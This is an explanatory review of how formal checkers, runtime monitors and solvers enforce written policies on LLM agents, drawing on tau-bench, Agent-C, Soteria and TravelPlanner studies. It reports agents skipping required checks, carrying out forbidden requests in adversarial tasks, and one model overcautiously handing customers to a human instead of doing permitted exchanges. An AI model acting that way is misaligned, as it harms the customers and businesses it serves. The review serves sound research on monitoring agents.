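# How much formal checking improves the norm compliance of language-model plans

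## Plans, norms, checkers and the scores studies report

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and does it by calling software tools, for example to look up a booking, cancel an order or write a file. Its plan is the sequence of actions or tool calls that the model proposes, whether fixed in advance or built step by step. Norms are rules about what an agent must, may or must not do, such as refund policies, traffic laws and safety rules. Organisations that use agents usually have such rules and commonly put them in the agent's prompt. This steers the model but does not guarantee that it will comply, as Winston, Winston and Just (2026) note in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*.

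Formal checking is meant to improve compliance. A person or a language model first translates the norms into formal rules, which are statements in a logic or rule language that a program can evaluate. This translation is called the formalization. A checker then accepts or rejects what the language model proposes. A checker is any program that decides by fixed logic whether a plan or action satisfies the formal rules. An alternative that takes less work is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an action complies. It can use the policy in plain English, but its verdicts carry no formal guarantee.

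Researchers disagree about how much formal checking improves the norm compliance of language-model plans, partly because they use different scores. The same set of runs can look like a large gain or a clear loss, depending on the score.

### One airline rule, from policy text to check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, gives its airline agent a written policy. Under this policy, the agent "can only cancel the whole trip that is not flown" and must transfer the case to a human if the passenger has already used any segment. The cancellation tool cancels whatever reservation the agent names and does not enforce this rule.

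He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a system that verifies plans and then monitors their execution, turned the line into a formula about the record of tool calls. With the names slightly simplified, it reads:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Before every call c to the cancellation tool, the agent must make a call c′ to a tool that checks flown status (c′ ≺ c). The check must concern the same reservation and must have returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. These conditions prevent the agent from cancelling before it checks, checking one reservation and cancelling another, or cancelling after learning that the passenger has already flown.

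The translation also changes the rule slightly, from a condition on the trip to a condition on the agent's conduct. An agent that read the flight dates in the reservation and correctly concluded that nothing had departed would respect the norm but break the formula, because it never called the checking tool. Yao and colleagues' list of airline tools does not include that tool, but the list from He and colleagues does. A small mismatch like this is harmless in practice, perhaps even desirable, but it means that the number of broken formal rules can differ from the number of broken norms.

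Suppose a customer writes "Cancel my reservation RES123", and the language model proposes this plan: look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, cancel if the answer is 24 or less, otherwise refuse. The plan respects a time limit in the policy but omits the flown-status check. The verifier built by He and colleagues works through the plan without running any tool. Along each path it logs the calls that the path would make, and at the end of the path it tests the formula against the log. The refusing path contains no cancellation, so the formula holds trivially. On the cancelling path, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so no suitable c′ exists and the formula is false. The verifier rejects the plan and reports which rule failed, and the language model writes a new plan, all before any reservation has changed.

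### Solvers, temporal logic and model checkers

Many checkers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, of which Z3 is the best known, to determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. The solver returns SAT if they can and UNSAT if they can't. Winston and colleagues check single tool calls this way. The policy is encoded as constraints, a language model extracts the facts of the case from the conversation, and the checker adds the condition that the policy permits the call. The call runs if the solver returns SAT. If it returns UNSAT, the checker blocks the call and returns the smallest set of conflicting constraints as an explanation, and the agent gets up to three attempts at a new plan. Much depends on how the constraints are worded. One encoding that Winston and colleagues obtained from an automated tool allowed cancellation within 24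 hours of booking but did not explicitly prohibit it later. For a booking 30 hours old, the solver could therefore set "cancellation allowed" to true without contradicting any constraint, and the call went through. A formal rule like this, which permits something the original norm forbids, is called under-constrained.

Temporal logic is a logic for rules about order and time. Its usual form, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The airline rule becomes "the agent does not cancel until a flown-status check has passed", and a rule for file handling might be "always, if the agent opens a file, it eventually closes it". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of a plan as a temporal-logic formula that the plan's finite sequence of steps either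 satisfies or does not. Plain LTL uses a fixed set of yes-or-no statements, so it cannot directly express "the same reservation". First-order versions can quantify over data, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its own rule language as close to these. When an agent has just opened a file, the file-handling rule is neither satisfied nor broken, so Kamath and colleagues use an SMT solver to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. They block a call only when no such continuation exists.

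A model checker starts from a model of a system's possible states and the moves between them. It explores the runs that the model allows and tests them against a temporal-logic formula. If a run breaks the formula, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. SPIN and NuSMV, which Dantas and colleagues name among the classical tools, are model checkers. A plan with branches is a small model. The faulty cancellation plan has two runs, and the counterexample would be "look up, compute hours, cancel". However, the verdict applies to the model, which is only a description of the real tools. If the flown-status tool returned "true" for a trip that the passenger had half completed, a plan could pass every check and still break the airline's policy.

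### Where a checker can act

In some systems, the language model translates the customer's request into a formal problem, and a planner or solver builds the plan by searching for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal within the rules. LLM+P, a 2023 system that He and colleagues discuss, uses a classical planner that reads PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL, every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For the airline, "this reservation has passed the flown-status check" would be a precondition of cancelling and an effect of a successful check. The planner could then never output a cancellation without the check before it, because that sequence would not count as a solution. If no permitted sequence reaches the goal, the planner returns no plan. The translation can still introduce errors. If the language model misstates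 the goal, the starting situation or the preconditions, the planner's solution is correct only for the misstated problem.

In plan verification, the language model writes the whole plan and a checker examines it before the agent carries out any of it. If the plan fails, the checker sends the model a diagnosis, and the model repairs the plan and resubmits it, usually within a fixed number of attempts. He and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriPlan, that uses the model checker PRISM to check schedules written by a language model against LTL constraints. In their own system, plans contain branches, so the checker can examine "cancel if the booking is recent, otherwise refuse" before the agent knows which case applies. Because the checker examines the whole plan, it can also reject a plan that lacks a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. The designer must decide what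 happens when the attempts run out, and He and colleagues let the agent proceed with the best partly verified plan and leave the remaining violations to a monitor.

A monitor inspects each action just before it runs and needs no plan in advance. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, checks the extended record against the rules, and either allows the call or blocks it. In the airline case, the agent looks up the reservation, which no rule restricts, and then tries to cancel. The monitor finds no flown-status check in the record, so it blocks the call with a message naming the missing step. The agent runs the check, gets "true" and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation. For models whose token probabilities they can access, Kamath and colleagues apply the rules slightly earlier, while the model is generating the call, and a call that breaks a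 rule is discarded and regenerated before it reaches the tool. Either way, a block can leave the agent in the middle of a task with some actions already done, and the language model has to find another way to continue.

Systems can combine these positions, as Soteria does. A checker can also review a run after it has ended. This is too late to prevent violations, but Kamath and colleagues use it to measure whether their agents complied.

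### Conformance, task completion and safe success

Take n tasks. For task i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one formal rule along the way and 0 if it broke none. Three scores follow:

- conformance = (1/n) Σ (1 − Vᵢ), the share of tasks without a violation
- task completion = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ, the share of tasks whose goal the agent reached, with or without a violation
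- safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ(1 − Vᵢ), the share of tasks both completed and free of violations

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies the drawbacks of blocking by an LLM judge. It uses the same formulas for task completion and safe success, and calls the difference between them the unsafe success rate.

An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. An agent without a checker attempts 100 tasks. It completes 60 but breaks a rule in 20 of those, and it also breaks a rule in 15 of the 40 it fails. With a checker that blocks every forbidden action, the agent completes 45 tasks and breaks no rule in any of the 100.

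| | No checker | Blocking checker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Completed, with a violation | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Not completed, no violation | 25 | 55 | +30 |
| Not completed, with a violation | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| **Conformance** | 65 | 100 | +35 |
| **Task completion** | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| **Safe success rate** | 40 | 45 | +5 |

The same checker thus produces a gain of 35 points, a loss of 15 or a gain of 5, and all three figures are correct. Which should matter most depends on how much harm a violation does compared with an unfinished task. A wrongly granted refund may do an airline less harm than fifteen dissatisfied customers, but disclosing someone else's address probably does at least as much.

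Conformance is easy to maximise. An agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human would score close to 100, depending on the rules about transfers, but would complete almost nothing. Readers also cannot calculate the safe success rate from conformance and completion alone. In percentages, it can be no higher than the lower of the two scores and no lower than their sum minus 100. If conformance is 65 and completion is 60, for example, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 25 to 60. When conformance is 100, the safe success rate equals the completion rate, because every completed task is a safe one.

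Score names vary from study to study, which causes confusion. He and colleagues use "utility" for task completion and "success rate" for safe success. Kamath and colleagues use "utility" for safe success, counting a completed task only if the agent also complied. Sah and colleagues use "task success rate" for task completion. A five-point rise in "utility" may therefore mean that an agent finishes more tasks, or that it finishes no more tasks than before but complies with the norms in more of them.

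Conformance also depends on which rules are checked, so two careful teams could score the same recordings differently. He and colleagues wrote 24 formulas for the airline tasks and 33 for the retail tasks. Sah and colleagues looked for three kinds of breach: changing a customer's data before verifying identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using identifiers that the agent had made up. Because the score counts tasks, a run with one minor breach is scored the same as a run with five serious ones. For this reason, some studies also report the total number of violations.

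### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Many of the studies use τ-bench or its successor. Yao and colleagues, at the company Sierra, built the original around two imaginary businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In each task the agent talks with a simulated customer, played by another language model. The customer model has hidden instructions that specify who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept. The agent has the company's written policy and a set of tools, which are its only way to read or change the company's database. The airline agent has six tools that change data, such as booking, cancelling and issuing a compensation certificate, and seven that do not. Some tools enforce part of the policy and return an error if, say, the payment method is not in the customer's profile. The tools do not check other rules, including the conditions for cancelling, so the agent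 must apply those itself.

The benchmark judges success mainly by the final state of the database. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome. After the conversation, a program compares the database with that outcome. If the customer asked for information, such as the exact amount of a refund, the agent's messages must also contain it. No human or language model has to grade the conversation, which makes scoring fast and objective.

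It also means the score misses some violations. Yao and colleagues warned that an agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation the policy demands and still receive full credit. Similarly, under the flown-flight rule, an agent that cancels without checking fails only if the passenger has already flown. Otherwise, it leaves the same database as an agent that checked. Many formal rules forbid such breaches of procedure even when the outcome is right.

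People can disagree about whether an agent broke a policy even when the policy is written down. He and colleagues describe a τ²-bench case in which an unguarded agent upgraded one reservation to business class, then cancelled it and a second one without checking whether either had been flown. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. The researchers count the missing check as a violation, and also the upgrade, which they consider an unintended way around the cancellation policy. The second violation is debatable, because the original τ-bench policy allows cabin changes on every reservation and cancellation of business flights at any time. The agent's final database also matched the benchmark's, which suggests that the reference solution includes the upgrade too.

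The airline tasks test rule-following more than the retail tasks do. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. Most retail successes evidently needed little more than common sense about how a shop works, so a high completion score in retail is weak evidence that an agent follows the written norms.

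Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds three times out of four scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. Pass^1 averaged over all tasks is the ordinary success rate.

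*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retail and airline tasks, again 115 and 50 of them, and adds 114 tasks for a telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent says to. Success in these tasks depends on conditions such as whether the phone has service again. The airline and retail tasks keep the old criteria. An agent must pass both the database check and the check on what it told the customer, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

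The simulated customers also introduce error. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The customer made a mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones, and the mistake made the task impossible in 13% and 12% respectively. The error rate presumably depends on the model that plays the customer, which varies between studies. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every customer, Sah and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and He and colleagues used the same model for customer and agent. This makes completion rates hard to compare across papers, so it is safest to compare agents with and without a checker within a single study. Even then, the airline set has only 50 tasks, so each task changes the completion rate by two percentage points in a single pass through the benchmark.

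## The case that checked agents comply fully and finish more tasks

Two teams that built checking systems argue that a strict checker need not lower task completion, even though blocking a forbidden action can leave a task unfinished. Kamath et al. built Agent-C, a monitor that checks each tool call as the language model produces it, and conclude that it "enables frontier models to achieve both high utility and safety". He et al. conclude from their tests of Soteria that "safety and utility need not be traded off".

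In its strongest form, the argument is that an agent that breaks a rule has often skipped an easy step, such as identifying the customer. If a program catches the omission before the tool runs and lets the agent try again, the agent can both follow the rule and complete the task. Blocking the call also helps when the customer wants something forbidden, because the agent should then refuse. Instructions in a prompt cannot guarantee any of this, and an LLM judge misses some violations and blocks some permitted calls. A checker that uses fixed logic makes neither mistake, provided that its formal rules are right.

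### Agent-C's rules and its question to the solver

The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, opened the order at once and disclosed its details without identifying her. Kamath and colleagues prevent this with a rule that reads, slightly simplified:

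Before(get_order_details(order), True, find_user_id_by_email(email), output = owner(order))

The first two parts specify when the rule applies: to every call that opens an order, with no further condition. The last two specify what must have happened earlier: a lookup by email that returned the owner of that order. The language has three predicates for order in time:

- **Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂):** whenever the agent calls tool P and condition φ₁ holds, it must already have called P′ in a way that satisfies φ₂.
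- **After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂):** whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, it must call P′ at some later point in a way that satisfies φ₂. An example is closing every file that it opens.
- **Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂):** the run must contain a call to P followed by a call to P′. An agent can satisfy Before and After by never calling P, but it cannot satisfy Seq that way. Put "not" in front of Seq, and the rule forbids the sequence.

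The record of tool calls does not always contain the facts needed to check a rule, so tool developers supply small read-only functions that Agent-C uses to query the database when the model proposes a call. For example, the retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts a refund if one of these functions confirms that the payment method matches the order, or if the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". The second condition is slightly too loose because it does not check that the card exists, although the refund tool may reject a nonexistent card.

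Customer confirmation is harder to check because it happens in the conversation. The researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval. Some rules require that call, so the checker can verify that the agent recorded an approval, but not that the customer gave one.

To check a run, Agent-C numbers the tool calls and stores the tool, inputs, relevant database facts and output of each. It translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". Before becomes:

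∀t. (toolₜ = P ∧ φ₁) ⇒ ∃t′. (t′ < t ∧ toolₜ′ = P′ ∧ φ₂)

The formula for After has t′ > t instead. Let τ be the run so far, including the proposed call, and let Ψ be the rules. Agent-C uses the Z3 solver to check whether ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable, where the double brackets stand for the translation into logic. Because ⟦τ⟧ fixes only the calls so far and leaves later ones open, SAT means that at least one compliant continuation exists, and UNSAT means that none does. Requiring every continuation to comply would be far too strict, because an agent can nearly always break some rule later.

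In Sofia Li's case, the rule requires a lookup before the proposed call, but that call is the first in the run. No later call can fix this, so the solver returns UNSAT. An agent with an open file gets SAT until it tries to finish, because it can still close the file. When it tries to finish, Agent-C adds a special end event, after which no tool call can occur, and queries the solver again. If the file is still open, the solver returns UNSAT and the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this error complies with the formal rules, assuming no other process changes the database in the meantime.

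### Backtracking and re-prompting

When a call fails the check, Agent-C tries to get a compliant one from the model, using a method that depends on how much access it has. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a program can read the probability of every possible next token and rewind the text. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model generates it again. The solver checks the completed call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C rewinds to the tool's name and makes the same violation less probable, which steers the model towards its next most likely call.

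Commercial providers do not expose all of these probabilities, so with GPT-5 and Claude, Agent-C discards the failed call and resends the whole prompt. If the attempts run out under either method, it inserts a harmless dummy call that returns an error message with possible reasons, which the model can read before continuing. The researchers ran Claude at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic. Resending the prompt therefore probably produced much the same call, and most of the corrections may have come from the error message.

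Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On retail tasks, its safe success rate was 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% with re-prompting. On airline tasks, the rates were 39.3% with backtracking and 36.7% with re-prompting. Conformance was 100% in all four cases. Backtracking also reduced output tokens by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks.

### Agent-C's results

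Kamath and colleagues tested five models on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with three trials of each. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's reservation. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model on every set of tasks. The table gives the other results for the ordinary tasks as percentages, with the result without a checker before each arrow and the result with Agent-C after it.

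| Model | Retail conformance, no checker | Retail safe success | Airline conformance, no checker | Airline safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 | 11.3 → 42.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 17.5 → 52.8 | 30.7 | 14.7 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 → 43.5 |

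The design almost guarantees full conformance, since the researchers score runs against the policy that the checker enforces. The safe success rates are more informative, and they rose in all ten comparisons. The three Qwen models gained between 18 and 36 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025, broke far fewer rules to begin with and gained between 1.5 and 4.8 points. Claude's gain on the airline tasks was less than one task out of 50.

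The researchers also tested two other guardrails on the Qwen models. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, DynaGuard raised conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but lowered safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one conversation the researchers examined, it rejected many tool calls. AgentSpec, a monitor whose rules consist of triggers and conditions, reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% safe success on the same tasks. Although AgentSpec only rejected forbidden calls, it had higher safe success than the unguarded agent in all six comparisons. Its safe success exceeded Agent-C's in only one, at 38.7% against 35.8% for Qwen3-32B on airline tasks.

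The adversarial tasks provide the best evidence for using a checker with the commercial models. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. In one task, it tried to send the refund for a credit-card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, although its prompt included a policy against this. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request.

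Dantas and colleagues, citing figures that appear in the abstract of the Agent-C paper, report that GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its "task utility" from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figures match the paper's detailed results averaged over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones, but the utility figures don't match the detailed results. GPT-5's average utility over the 165 ordinary tasks rose from 61.0% to 64.3%, a gain of 3.3 points instead of 4.5.

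"Utility" in this study also means completing a task without breaking the rules, and Kamath and colleagues do not report how many tasks were completed in total. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 without a checker completed 38.0% within the rules, and its total could be as high as 66.7% if all its violations occurred in completed tasks. With Agent-C it completed 42.8%. GPT-5 therefore completed more tasks within the rules with Agent-C, but it may have completed fewer overall. The same uncertainty applies to the other four models.

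### Soteria: proving a plan before the first action

Agent-C's solver can show that a compliant continuation exists, but the language model still has to find one. Soteria, by He and colleagues, is meant to give the agent such a continuation from the start. The language model writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier tries to prove the plan correct before the agent calls any tool.

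Each plan is a guarded transition system, made up of states that represent stages of a procedure and transitions between them. A transition can call a tool and store the result. It may also have a guard, a yes-or-no condition on the stored results that determines whether the agent may take the transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if the agent has completed the request, or in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue. Soteria rejects plans that contain loops.

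The faulty cancellation plan from the previous section has this structure:

1. LOOKUP retrieves the reservation.
2. CHECK_AGE computes the hours since booking.
3. CHECK_RULES leads to DO_CANCEL if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise to the halting state NOT_PERMITTED.
4. DO_CANCEL cancels the reservation and leads to the accepting state DONE.

Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. For each state, Soteria computes a formula that describes all the values that the plan's variables could have at that point. At CHECK_RULES, for example, the formula combines what the reservation tool and the time tool guarantee about their results. Dafny then tries to prove three properties:

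- **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Whenever the plan calls a tool, the precondition must hold. A payment tool might require a positive amount, for instance.
- **Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and the agent must never get stuck in a state with no available transition. The cancellation plan passes, because "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. With "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.
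- **Policy compliance.** Every path to an end state must satisfy all the formal rules.

The cancellation plan fails on policy compliance because it omits the flown-status check. The corrected version adds a CHECK_FLOWN state between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE. The verifier also tracks which tool results contributed to each variable, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the reservation record, which prevents the model from making one up.

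Long plans are harder to get right, but most requests combine a few standard procedures. He et al. prepare a library of sub-plans for procedures such as cancellations and refunds, and verify each one in advance. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier checks the larger plan using only the sub-plan's precondition and postcondition. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model only has to connect two sub-plans. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds in a test of GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks produced a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

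The language model may depart from a verified plan and break a rule, so Soteria's monitor checks every call, even when the plan was fully verified. Unlike Agent-C, the monitor evaluates the rules directly on the record of calls, without a solver.

The agent sees the plan as a worklist, a flowchart that Soteria simplifies as results arrive. If the time tool returns 26 hours, Soteria removes the question this answers and shows only the steps that still apply. After the monitor blocks a premature cancellation, the worklist directs the agent to CHECK_FLOWN and the steps that follow it. If the plan contains no suitable alternative, the model has to work one out, with the plan and the reason for the block in its prompt.

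The worklist is only guidance, so the agent may also look up a second reservation if the customer asks and no rule forbids it. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a stricter mode that blocks every call outside the plan.

### Soteria's results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. They added 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures with many tools, and chose ones that involve terminals, files and documents. For each benchmark, a language model drafted the formal rules and the researchers corrected them, which took a few hours. They tested four models, each with up to eight planning retries and one attempt per task.

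One of the four baselines was an agent with the policy in its prompt but no guardrail. Another used NeMo Guardrails as an LLM judge for every action. The other two used AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which both check formal rules while the agent runs. The table compares safe success rates, in percent, for the best baseline and Soteria.

| Model | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | Toolathlon |
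|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria's conformance was 100% in all twelve cases, and no baseline exceeded 93%. As with Agent-C, this is largely because the monitor enforces the rules that define the score. Soteria's safe success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 27.5% for the best baselines, which is the basis for the researchers' headline claim of 1.7 times the success rate.

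Unlike the Agent-C study, the Soteria study also reports raw completion. Compared with the agent without a guardrail, Soteria raised raw completion by 10 to 24 points on airline tasks and by 8 to 37 points on retail tasks. The Toolathlon results give weaker support, because raw completion fell for both Claude models and Haiku's improvement in safe success amounts to two extra tasks. The airline results also need some caution, because Soteria's lead over AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini was much smaller in repeated runs with fewer planning retries.

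The strongest model in the study, Opus 4.6, made the largest single gain. This contrasts with the small gains that Agent-C produced for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests that Soteria helps in some way beyond preventing violations.

### Why a check might raise success

One explanation is that many violations are omissions, which an agent can often repair with one more call. *MANTRA* (2026) presents a method for generating compliance benchmarks and tests six models on 285 tasks. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out a call that was required, either on its own or before or after another step. Weaker models in particular tended to change data before reading any.

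Kamath and colleagues describe one such repair with Agent-C. A customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles, and Qwen3-8B first tried to open the order without identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked up the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange. With DynaGuard in place of Agent-C, the agent opened the order without identifying the customer and failed the task. Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's gains to its ability to produce a compliant alternative instead of only blocking. The comparison of backtracking and re-prompting partly supports this explanation, because the two methods of finding an alternative led to different safe success rates while conformance stayed at 100%.

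Blocking a wrong action can be enough to pass some tasks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of language models as policy checkers, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench require the agent to refuse a request. If the agent gives up after a block on one of these, the database may match what the benchmark requires. Part of the improvement on airline tasks could therefore come from blocking wrong actions rather than helping the agent find the right ones.

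Checking a whole plan makes it possible to enforce rules about later steps. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. NeMo Guardrails could block a write that lacked an earlier read, but could not make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria accepts a plan as verified only if every path to an accepting state includes the later read. Without a guardrail, Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks, and with Soteria it broke none. Its safe completions rose from one task to seven, but its raw completions rose only from six to seven, so the gain came mostly from better compliance rather than from finishing more tasks.

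The plan also specifies when the agent should act, which probably explains Opus 4.6's large gain on retail tasks. Without a guardrail, Opus was often too cautious. In one task, it identified the customer, found the order and looked up the product, repeated several of these steps, and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected type of database change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it used Soteria.

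This is good evidence that the plan helped, but weaker evidence that formal checking did. Opus's main problem was inaction, which a plan might have solved even if no program had verified it. The baseline agents also had no library of sub-plans. Both studies describe individual cases of agents recovering after a block, but neither reports how often a blocked agent went on to complete its task.

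## The case for letting the solver write the plan

When a checker rejects a plan or blocks a call, the language model still has to come up with a better one. In some systems, such as LLM+P, the model only states the problem, and a planner or solver writes the plan. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, reported a success rate of 93.9% for such a system on a travel-planning benchmark. OpenAI's o1-preview, which they considered the strongest model of the time, reached 10.0% on its own. The gap is almost twice the largest gain that He and colleagues measured with Soteria.

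Advocates of this approach argue that language models and solvers have opposite strengths. A language model interprets requests well, but it generates text by probability and easily misses a condition when many must hold at once. A solver needs the request translated into constraints, but it then returns only plans that satisfy them, and it finds one whenever one exists and time allows. Advocates therefore expect the largest gains when the language model translates the request and the solver writes the plan.

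### The TravelPlanner benchmark

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips within the United States and a database of nearly four million records. Of the requests, 45 are for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. For each day of the trip, the agent must specify the city, transport, meals, attractions and accommodation.

The traveller states the hard constraints, such as dates, a budget or a type of accommodation, but not the commonsense ones, such as the rule that two journeys cannot overlap. The main score, the final pass rate, is the share of requests whose plans satisfy every constraint of both kinds, so it is closest to the safe success rate. The benchmark's designers made sure that each request has at least one solution.

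When GPT-4 had all the necessary information in its prompt, it satisfied 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints in the test set, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied every commonsense constraint. Its final pass rate was 4.4%, which fell to 0.6% when it had to collect the information with tools.

### From a travel request to a plan

Suppose a traveller wants to visit two cities in five days, which takes three journeys: out, between the cities and home. The system built by Hao and colleagues deals with the request as follows:

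1. The language model writes instructions in plain English for stating the problem. For the dates, it writes that there are three journeys, that the first is on day 0 and the last on day 4, and that the second may be on any day in between.
2. The model turns each instruction into Python code, which looks up flights, hotels and other data and passes the constraints to the Z3 solver. The dates become t₀ = 0, t₂ = 4 and t₀ < t₁ < t₂. Further constraints cover the budget, the accommodation and so on.
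3. Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the constraints together. If it finds them, they make up the itinerary, and the model writes it out in English.
4. If no such values exist, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The model uses this to suggest a change to the request.

In one case, the core showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The model looked up the route, found no flights between St. Petersburg and Rockford, searched for destinations the traveller could reach, and suggested one of them. If the traveller agrees to such a change, the model edits the code and runs the solver again. Otherwise, it suggests another change.

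As with LLM+P, a mistake in stating the problem carries over into the plan. If the model leaves out the budget, for example, Z3 can return an unaffordable trip.

### Results and hand-written guidance

The two headline figures come from different models and different sets of requests. Claude 3 Opus with the solver scored 93.9% on the test set, while o1-preview attempted only the 180 validation requests. The choice of set hardly matters, because Claude 3 Opus with the solver scored 93.3% on the validation requests. Comparing the same model with and without the solver is more informative. GPT-4 rose from 4.4% to 90.2% on the test set when it used the solver, so the gain does not depend on comparing a strong model with a weak one.

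Mistral-Large, which is weaker at writing the code, reached only 67.8% with the solver. In most of its failures it produced no plan, and 97.0% of the plans it did deliver on the test set were correct. For a customer, a missing plan is usually less harmful than a faulty one that looks complete.

The prompts contained a lot of hand-written guidance. Hao and colleagues took three requests from the training set and wrote full instructions for each, divided into nine parts on subjects such as destinations, dates and transport. They also wrote code for almost every instruction and tuned the prompts on other training requests. The test requests use the same types of constraint, so the model mostly has to recognise which known constraints a request contains and adapt the code that a person wrote for them. The exact wording of the prompts mattered less. When another model paraphrased all of them,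 GPT-4's pass rate on the validation set fell from 93.3% to 86.7%.

To test new types of constraint, the researchers wrote 39 requests for international Christmas trips that were impossible as stated. The travellers could ask for non-stop flights, particular airlines or particular kinds of attraction, none of which appeared in the original examples. The researchers added a few lines describing these constraints to the prompt, but no new worked examples. The system then negotiated with simulated travellers to find a feasible trip, succeeding in 78.6% of cases within ten rounds and 81.6% within twenty.

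The success rate was 89.7% within ten rounds when the traveller accepted every suggestion, but 59.0% when the traveller refused to change the budget. This difference matters for norms because a customer who can raise a holiday budget still cannot waive an airline's refund policy. An agent bound by such a policy has to change some other part of the request or refuse it.

### Newer models without a solver

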